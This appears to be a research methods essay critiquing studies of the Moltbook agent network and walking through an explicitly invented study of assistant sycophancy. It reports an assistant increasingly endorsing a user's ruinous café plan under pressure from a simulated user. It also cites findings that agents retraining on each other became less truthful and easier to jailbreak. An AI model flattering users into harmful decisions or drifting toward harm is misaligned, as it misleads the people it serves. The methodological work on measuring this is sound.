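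Nobody knows how many people were behind the agents on Moltbook. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, and an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop, but the platform couldn't guarantee that. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 owner accounts on the social network X, almost all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. However, 98.8% of those accounts had the default picture and the median account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them.

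Li found strong evidence of at least one bot farm. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Across all the dated comments from the four accounts, 99.8% fell on a single day. Independent agents would be very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance.

### The timing method

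Li used the heartbeat to separate the owners' influence from the agents' own activity. The idea is that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post breaks the rhythm. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the standard deviations are 0.71 and 5.78 hours. The CoV is therefore 0.18 for the first agent and 1.44 for the second.

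Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% had regular timing, 54.8% had irregular timing, and 29.9% fell in between. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, posted too rarely. Li reports that moving the thresholds by 0.1 didn't change the overall patterns, but had no accounts with known operators to test the thresholds on.

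An agent can have irregular timing without any human prompting, because it decides at each heartbeat whether to post. If it posts with probability p each time, independently, then over many posts

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. One that posts at half of them scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group, even if its owner never intervenes.

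A shutdown of the site during the study could push even an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals over the upper threshold. An agent that posted every four hours for the 14 days of data, except for the 44 hours Li says the site was offline, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. Its average gap would be 4.54 hours, with a standard deviation of 4.62 hours and a CoV of 1.02. Li mentions excluding only gaps shorter than a second, so this agent would apparently count as human-influenced.

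On 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers, Moltbook also changed its instructions to agents, from checking the site every four hours to checking every 30 minutes (Zerhoudi and colleagues). If an agent posted at every check for the five days before and after the change, the intervals between its posts would have a coefficient of variation of 1.24.

Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, taking irregular timing as a sign of automated scripts. Of the 100 most active agents still present at the end of their data, 99 were irregular, with bursts of activity between long pauses. The busiest agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a person typing. They counted comments as well as posts and used a lower threshold, so their result doesn't directly contradict Li's. But irregular timing isn't enough to identify a human.

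Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence. An owner can write "found a religion" in the personality file once and then let the agent run on its timer. Li expected irregular timing to go with signs of human influence in the content, such as advertising, but the association was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was not significant. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence, but it could also mean that at least one of them doesn't capture human influence at all.

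### What the shutdown can validate

Li therefore used the shutdown as the main test of the method. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's login. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

But after the shutdown, every agent needed a person to log it in again, whether or not that person had ever told it what to post. The agents that returned early therefore had attentive owners. Those owners may well have prompted their agents more often, but the shutdown doesn't show that they did. The test is also partly circular, because an account that posted before and after the shutdown has a long gap in its record, which raises its CoV. Calculating the CoV only from posts before the shutdown would avoid this.

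Some of the figures are inconsistent. The stated start and end of the shutdown, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart, not 44. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% of classified accounts with irregular timing. Li also reports that 47.9% of active accounts had regular timing in the three days after the restart, up from 9.2% around the time of the breach, and attributes this to heartbeat agents resuming before human operators did. If either order of return counts as support for the method, the shutdown can't refute it.

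### Tracing six viral subjects

Li used keywords to find the first post on each of six subjects that had attracted attention, then compared how common each subject was before and after the shutdown.

| Subject | First poster's timing | Share before → after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% → 4.0% | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% → 0.18% | Probably human |
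| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Fell 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 0.43% → 0.06% | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 17.2% → 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75% → 0.48% | Mixed |

None of the six subjects began with a clearly autonomous account, which Li presents as a central finding. But Li could classify only four of the first posters. Since 15.3% of classified accounts had regular timing, four accounts picked at random would include no accounts with regular timing about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

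A fall in a subject's share after the shutdown isn't a reliable sign of human effort either. Under Li's rules, a subject counts as probably human if its share falls by more than half, and Li classified hostility to humans by this rule alone. Yet the share for "my human" fell almost fourfold, which Li attributes to a disruption of the platform's suggestions. The share of promotional posts also rose from 20.1% to 28.0%, which reduced the combined share of all other posts.

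Finding the first post doesn't explain why so many others followed. Li counted 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness. Copies of Claude Opus 4 also turned to the subject when talking only to each other, and Moltbook's file included a suggestion to start a discussion about "AI/agent life". Many agents could therefore have raised the subject without a human request or any influence from other agents.

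Checking individual posts gives better evidence of human involvement. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. So people probably staged some of the famous posts, but the timing data can't show how many.

### Changes to the platform's instructions

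Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the platform's influence more directly by recovering 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and comparing behaviour before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, new agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote its heartbeat file to instruct agents not to post just because it had been a while, and daily posts fell by 48%.

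These comparisons have no group of agents that kept the old instructions, and activity on the site was changing rapidly anyway. A hard limit on comments also lowers activity whatever the agents try to do.

The researchers have only weak evidence for their conclusion that agents ignore general advice but follow explicit steps. The rewritten file told agents to upvote comments they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. It also made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The data cover only four days after this change, so a slower effect is possible.

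The files may still partly explain the lack of conversation. Across the whole period, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, but until March the heartbeat checklist had no step for checking replies.

### Drift from a stated persona

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare agents' profile descriptions with what they wrote. The average similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over seven days. The study also split each agent's history at its most upvoted post. For 71% of 9,214 agents, later posts were less similar to the description than earlier ones. The paper suggests that social rewards pull agents away from their personas.

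The study's shuffled baseline makes the seven-day decline hard to interpret. Pairing descriptions with content from randomly chosen agents gave a median similarity of 0.491. By the end of the week, the average agent's writing was no closer to its own description than to a randomly chosen agent's. Even on the first day, the agents' writing showed little of the described personas that could later be lost.

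The upvote result has no comparison group. If agents' posts become less similar to their descriptions over time anyway, splitting an agent's history at almost any point could show a decline. Token spam could also cause the decline, because a line of code for creating tokens doesn't resemble most agents' descriptions. Such spam made up 57.2% of all posts, with 356,389 on 9 February alone. To isolate the effect of upvotes, a researcher could remove the token posts and compare the upvoted agents with similar agents that received few upvotes, splitting their histories on the same dates.

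### Do closed societies lose safety?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim, that a society of agents that keeps learning from itself in complete isolation can't stay safe. Each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, so information about human values can't increase:

I(values; models after round t + 1) ≤ I(values; models after round t)

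Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The inequality doesn't prove that the information declines, because it could also stay the same. To prove a decline, Wang and colleagues add assumptions, mainly that rare but safe behaviour drops out of the training samples and then fades from the models.

Moltbook is a poor test of this theory. The theory is about models that retrain on their own output, whereas the heartbeat only has agents read and write posts. Moltbook isn't closed either, since people run the agents and can write as them. The paper's examples include Crustafarianism and a call for AI autonomy by WinWard, one of the four accounts in Li's bot farm.

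Their laboratory experiment is more relevant. Agents based on Qwen3 8B went through 20 rounds in two systems. In one, a questioner and a solver retrained on each other's output. In the other, agents stored summaries of their conversations in memory. Both systems became less truthful and easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. In the retraining system, the harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

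But the experiment had no condition with outside feedback, so it doesn't show that isolation caused the decline. It also had no lone agent with the same amount of training or memory, so it doesn't show that a society was necessary. Further training alone may have caused the decline. The paper that Wang and colleagues cite for their harmfulness scale reports in its title that fine-tuning can compromise safety even when users don't intend it.

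### Naming conventions in a controlled society

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a much more tightly controlled experiment. In each round, a script pairs agents at random, and both pick a name from a list, such as F or J. They gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own past rounds, and its prompt mentions one partner but not the wider population. Even so, whole populations settle on a single name.

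Random pairing rules out ranking and lasting relationships as explanations, and no name is rewarded more than another. Even when agents tested alone showed no initial preference, populations chose some names more often than others, which the researchers call collective bias. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, and small groups of these agents could overturn an established convention.

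Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The script makes an agent drop all other names after a match, so they consider it trivial that the agent repeats the name. The models may also have learned from their training data how such games end. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the name as the best move after a match. The models were worse at predicting the global outcome, though many still predicted it correctly.

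Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiment, respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They point out that different pairs first match on different names, so agents that always stuck to their first match would prevent a general consensus. All the models they asked answered that they were playing against one opponent. They add that agents that were only reproducing a known outcome wouldn't switch from an established name to one used by a minority.

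The criticism weakens any claim that the agents invented the rule of repeating what worked. Training probably supplied it, and the script reinforced it. But the rule doesn't determine which name the agents settle on, and the minority experiments are good evidence that agents influence each other.

The source of the collective bias is less clear. An agent with no initial preference may still favour F after a mixed history of Fs and Js. Giving lone agents scripted histories of this kind would show whether the bias is already present in their replies.

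Researchers also need to run the whole society several times, because agents that interact aren't independent observations. A single population of 1,000 agents that settles on a name provides only one result. If two names are equally likely to win, the chance that at least 18 of 20 separate populations settle on the same one is about 0.04%.

### Controls for an agent society

Most of the necessary controls are impossible on a live site, but researchers can run them in a private copy of the site. In a hypothetical example, 200 agents in such a copy mention religion in 12% of their posts by day seven.

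Each agent should first run alone, with the same files and timer and a fixed feed of neutral posts. If the lone agents mention religion in 11% of their posts, the society adds very little. An empty feed would be a worse comparison because it would also leave the agents with nothing to react to.

To test the effect of ranking, the researcher can choose at random which posts each agent sees. If the rate falls to 4%, the ranking was probably concentrating attention on religious posts. Random exposure also lets the researcher compare agents that saw a religious post with agents that didn't.

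In the shuffled version, each agent reads posts from the same hour of another run of the society. The posts are realistic, but the agents that wrote them can't respond to the agent reading them. If the rate stays at 12%, the behaviour doesn't require agents to influence each other in both directions, though they may still be copying what they read.

The researcher should also remove the platform's hints one at a time, by deleting suggested topics and varying the community named in the examples. It is better to assign whole societies at random to the old or new file than to give the new file to half the agents in one society, because those agents could pass its effects on to the other half. The societies given the old file also serve as the comparison group that Zerhoudi and colleagues lacked.

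Finally, the software should record what triggered each post (the timer, another agent's message or the owner) and every change to the personality file. Researchers could then run Li's timing method on accounts with known operators and count its mistakes. All posts should go through this software, since an owner could otherwise post directly with the agent's key and bypass the record.

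## A worked study from first check to reported result

This example and all its numbers are invented. The researcher in it controls both models and the script, unlike a researcher watching Moltbook.

A simulated user tells an assistant about a plan to put all their savings into a café that opens only when it rains. The simulator is instructed to stay friendly and defend the plan. Each conversation has 30 turns. The user asks "So should I do it?" in both their first and last messages. The assistant endorses the plan in 20% of its first replies and 60% of its last ones. The researcher wants to know how much of that rise would happen without this user, and how much depends on the user reacting to the assistant.

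### Faults to rule out first

Before a chat model reads a conversation, software joins the messages into a single text. A template puts special markers around each message to show who wrote it, and the model produces an end marker when it finishes its reply, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or a trailing space in the template can make a trained model perform significantly worse.

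| Fault | How it could raise the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated replies | The token limit cuts off the warning at the end of a long reply | Count the replies that hit the limit at each turn |
| Wrong role labels | The assistant takes the user's praise of the café for its own opinion | Read the full text each model received at turns 2 and 30 |
| Stray end markers | A marker inside a message makes the assistant continue as the user | Search every message for marker text |
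| Hidden system prompt | The software adds an instruction that the researcher never wrote | Compare the text the model received with the text the researcher intended |
| Changed model version | The live runs use a newer, more agreeable version than the controls | Run all conditions in random order over the same days |
| Judge sees the turn or condition | The judge expects late replies to be sycophantic | Remove both from the judge's prompt |

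Hidden system prompts are easy to miss. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the software for the model Dream 7B inserts "You are a helpful assistant" by default, while the software for LLaDA 8B inserts nothing. Templates can differ even between sizes of one model, a problem that *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes in a study of simulated buyers and sellers. Its researchers checked every prompt before the evaluation and confirmed that no template markers had leaked into the text the buyer saw.

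A model can change while its version name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may change their software or hardware, or modify the model to block a new jailbreak. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes such changes from swapping in another model, because the provider still considers the model the same one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists a new system prompt and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, among the possible changes. Running the conditions in random order spreads any change across all of them. Sending the same few test prompts every day can reveal when a change happened.

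In the café study, 15% of replies after turn 20 hit the token limit. The assistant usually praised the café's charm first and left its objection, the weather forecast, for the end, so the limit often cut the objection off. The first run ended at 0.68, and raising the limit lowered the endpoint to 0.60.

### Validating the judge

Two people label 200 replies from each condition, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They discuss any disagreements until they settle on a label. The researcher then calculates the judge's sensitivity, the share of endorsements it recognizes, and its specificity, the share of other replies it correctly marks as not endorsing the plan. Suppose these are 0.90 and 0.95. If the true endorsement rate is θ, the judge will report on average

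p = 0.90·θ + 0.05·(1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting for the judge's mistakes changes its raw scores of 0.22 and 0.56 to 0.20 and 0.60, so the rise is larger than it first looked. The other café results below include the same correction.

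The number of labels needed depends on the judge. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and about 200 labels bring the width of the 95% interval below 0.1, provided the judge has scored a very large number of replies.

The correction can go wrong if the judge makes different mistakes early and late in a conversation. Suppose its specificity falls to 0.75 on late replies because they are long and it overlooks polite objections. A raw score of 0.56 would then mean a true rate of 0.48. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a difference of this kind between models. It measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using the same correction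 for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The café study therefore needs labels from every condition.

Selecting the checked conversations at random also matters. Shekkizhar and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95.1% for their echoing judge, but the judge had flagged half of the conversations in that check, which inflates the figure. Reweighting the results to match their other sample, where the judge flagged 28% of conversations, gives about 88%.

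### Blinding the judge

The judge's prompt contains a one-sentence description of the café, the question "So should I do it?" and a single reply. It omits the turn number, the condition, the model names and any earlier scores.

Telling a judge to ignore such details may not be enough. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a low earlier score. This lowered the scores that seven of the models gave. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a follow-up test, a warning to disregard the extra information didn't reduce the effect.

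Labels showing who wrote a text also affect how models rate it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. Average ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the sets were labeled "your own selection" than when they were labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

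The judge should still come from a different developer than the assistant, since a judge might favour its own model's style even when the conversations are unlabelled. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges in a medical evaluation favoured their own conversations at every length tested, from two to eight turns.

If the judge's prompt includes examples, half should be endorsements. Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that examples skewed towards "yes" raised a judge's acceptance rate by about 20 to 30 percentage points, while examples skewed towards "no" didn't lower it by as much.

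The judge has to see the whole conversation because some behaviours make sense only in context. In *ImpactBench*, the judge reads the full transcript but isn't shown the simulator's instructions or told whether the behaviour it is looking for counts as good or bad. A judge that reads 30 turns can tell that a reply comes late. To test whether this affects its verdicts, the researcher can move 100 first-turn replies to the end of long transcripts. If the judge marks 22% of them as endorsements in their original place and 32% at the end, 10 percentage points of the apparent rise in endorsements come from the judge.

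The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same conversation. The judge in ImpactBench scored 240 conversations three times each and gave the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them.

### The results of the controls

The researcher now changes what comes before the final question. The neutral scripted user describes the café and asks about things like rent and coffee machines, without defending the plan. For the replay, the researcher records the simulator talking to a calm model that neither praises nor attacks the café, then sends the simulator's messages to the assistant.

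| What the assistant has read before its reply | Endorses the plan | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opening message | 0.20 | |
| Neutral text as long as the full conversation, then the opening message | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A 30-turn conversation with a neutral scripted user | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| A replay of the simulator's messages to the calm model | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| A live conversation with the simulator | 0.60 | 0.15 |

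The 0.05 step estimates the effect of a long text unrelated to cafés. The 0.03 step is the additional effect of discussing the plan, which also fills the context with the assistant's own replies about it.

The 0.17 step comes from replacing neutral messages with the simulator's. In its messages, the simulator defends the plan. The messages can't change in response to the assistant, although they still reflect the calm model's influence.

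The live loop adds 0.15 to endorsement, for at least two possible reasons. The simulator may become more insistent when this assistant encourages it, or its messages may be more persuasive because they answer what the assistant said. To separate these, the researcher can replay messages recorded in live conversations with the same assistant. If endorsement is then 0.56, about 0.11 of the increase comes from the different messages the simulator writes to this assistant, and the remaining 0.04 comes from those messages responding to the assistant's current replies.

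### Why the steps are not shares of blame

It is tempting to divide 0.17 by the total rise of 0.40 and say that the simulator's messages cause 43% of the problem. But the size of a step depends on what the researcher has already added. Suppose the researcher also tests short conversations, using only the last five messages from the neutral user or from the recorded simulator:

| | Last five messages only | All 30 messages |
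|---|---|---|
| Neutral scripted user | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Recorded simulator | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The simulator's messages add 0.10 in a short conversation and 0.17 in a long one. Lengthening the conversation adds 0.08 with the neutral user and 0.15 with the simulator. Persuasion and length strengthen each other, so 0.07 of the rise appears only when both are present. Averaging the two orders would attribute 0.135 to the simulator, which is not its effect in either the short or the long conversation.

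A step also includes everything that changed between two conditions, whatever the researcher calls it. Kapetanovic and colleagues had an intermediate condition that said only that the text was a revision. Their full condition added both the earlier score and an attempt number, so they point out that comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

### What 900 turns are worth

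The judge scores every reply in the first 30 live conversations, which gives 900 scores. Scores within a conversation aren't independent, because an assistant that has endorsed the café at turn 12 will probably endorse it again at turn 13.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) defines it. With m turns per conversation, the design effect is

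1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With 30 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between turns in the same conversation, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 900 turns carry about as much information as 900 / 9.7, or 93, independent ones. If the average over all turns is 0.40, the correct 95% margin of error is about 0.10, rather than the 0.03 we would get by treating the turns as independent.

When all the conversations have the same length, the researcher can make the correction by averaging the scores within each conversation and calculating the standard error from the 30 averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors that also works for groups of different sizes. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the formula raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws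 whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time.

Thirty conversations is a small sample even for these methods. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups when the data are this limited.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) shows how much the correction can matter. In 202 conversations between people and chatbots, 81 associations looked significant when Schessl treated the turns as independent, but only 47 did after correction. The other 34 aren't necessarily false, since a real but weak effect can also fail the stricter test. However, in a separate part of the data, 57% of the associations that passed the correction appeared again, compared with 30% of those that failed it.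 The correction may still be too weak, because all 202 conversations came from only five people, and each person's conversations are probably alike.

Replays can have the same problem. If the researcher makes 400 replays from ten recordings, each recording appears 40 times. With a correlation of 0.3 between replays of the same recording, the design effect is 12.7, so the 400 replays give about as much information as 31 independent ones. Each replay should be made from a different recording.

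The endpoint uses only one reply per conversation, so the design effect for turns doesn't apply to it. But in the first 30 conversations, 0.60 means 18 endorsements, with a margin of about 0.18. The researcher therefore runs 400 conversations in each condition. After allowing for errors in the judge's correction, the steps have these 95% intervals:

- Neutral text: 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14)
- Neutral conversation: 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12)
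- The simulator's messages: 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27)
- The live loop: 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25)

The study provides evidence that the simulator's messages have an effect and that the live loop adds to it. It can't show whether neutral text or neutral conversation has any effect. Using the same opening messages in every condition and comparing matched conversations, as Miller recommends for test questions, would usually narrow the intervals.

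### Conversations that end early

The café conversations all run to turn 30. If either side could leave, the average could rise even though no assistant changed its behaviour.

Suppose that in 300 conversations the assistant is sceptical throughout and endorses the plan 10% of the time, while in another 100 it is agreeable throughout and endorses it 50% of the time. The average at turn 1 is 0.20. If 250 of the sceptical conversations end early because the user gives up, the average at turn 30 is

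(50 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.50) / 150 = 0.37

The rise from 0.20 to 0.37 comes entirely from which conversations are left.

In published studies, when a conversation ends often depends on its outcome. Laban and colleagues stopped a conversation when the assistant solved the task, so their latest turns come only from conversations where it hadn't yet succeeded. In ImpactBench, the simulated user could end the conversation before the limit of six turns. Averaging over all turns is also a problem because it gives long conversations more weight, and Schessl's conversations ranged from 11 to 507 exchanges.

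The researcher should report how many conversations remain at each turn and who ended the others. It also helps to calculate the lowest and highest possible endorsement rates. If 40 of 400 conversations end early and the assistant endorses the plan in 216 of the other 360, the rate among those 360 is 0.60. Counting all the missing replies as refusals gives 0.54, and counting them all as endorsements gives 0.64. Repeating each conversation's last score until turn 30, a common practice in other fields, assumes that the score would not have changed.

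### What other results would have meant

The table shows what the researcher could conclude from other patterns, assuming that the differences are larger than chance would explain.

| Neutral text | Scripted user | Replay | Live | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | Long text is enough to produce most of the rise, even without a conversation |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | A long discussion of the plan is enough, even if the user doesn't defend it |
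| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.60 | The simulator's messages are enough, even if they can't react to the assistant |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.60 | The rise depends on the live loop, unless the replayed messages were too incoherent to persuade |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.60 | The simulator's messages raise endorsement, and the live loop raises it further |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.60 | The simulator is less persuasive with this assistant than with the calm model |
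| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | The simulator adds little, so an earlier live score of 0.60 that disappeared after a label fix was a setup fault |

None of these patterns shows what the assistant would do with people, which would take a separate human check.

### A cheaper version

A researcher with little money should keep the live conversations and the ones with the neutral scripted user. The difference between them is 0.32, which is large enough to detect in a small study. With 50 conversations of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.18.

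One person can then label the 100 final replies by hand, in random order and without seeing which condition each came from, so there is no need to validate a judge. The neutral-text control also takes little compute, because each run needs only one reply from the assistant.

This version can show that the simulator matters, but it can't separate the simulator's habits from its reactions to the assistant. Separating them requires a replay, and the difference of 0.15 between the replay and the live loop is harder to detect. Even with hand labels, the researcher would need about 170 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it.

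Cutting a conversation from 30 turns to 15 reduces the input text to about a quarter, because the assistant rereads the whole history at every turn. But the shorter conversation might end before the assistant starts to like the café.

### Reporting the finding

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate of harmful replies belongs to the model, the test procedure and the scoring rule together. The same is true of the endorsement rate, so the report should describe all three. For the café study, it could read:

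Assistant A endorsed a user's plan in 60% of its replies at turn 30 (95% interval 53–67%), compared with 20% at turn 1. The plan was to put all of the user's savings into a café that opens only when it rains. A language model instructed to defend the plan simulated the user. Endorsement was 25% after neutral text of equal length, 28% after a conversation with a neutral scripted user, and 45% after a replay of the simulator's messages to a calm model. Replacing the neutral user's messages with the simulator's raised endorsement by 17 points (7 to 27), and the live loop raised it by a further 15 (5 to 25). These increases depend on the order of the comparisons and are not shares of the total cause. The effects of neutral text and neutral conversation were too small to distinguish from zero. Each condition had 400 conversations of fixed length, run in random order over the same four days. A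 judge model from another developer scored single replies without seeing the turn or condition, and the estimates allow for its errors, measured on 200 hand-labelled replies per condition. The study used one plan and one simulated user, and it did not test the assistant with people. The transcripts, prompts, script and model versions are public.
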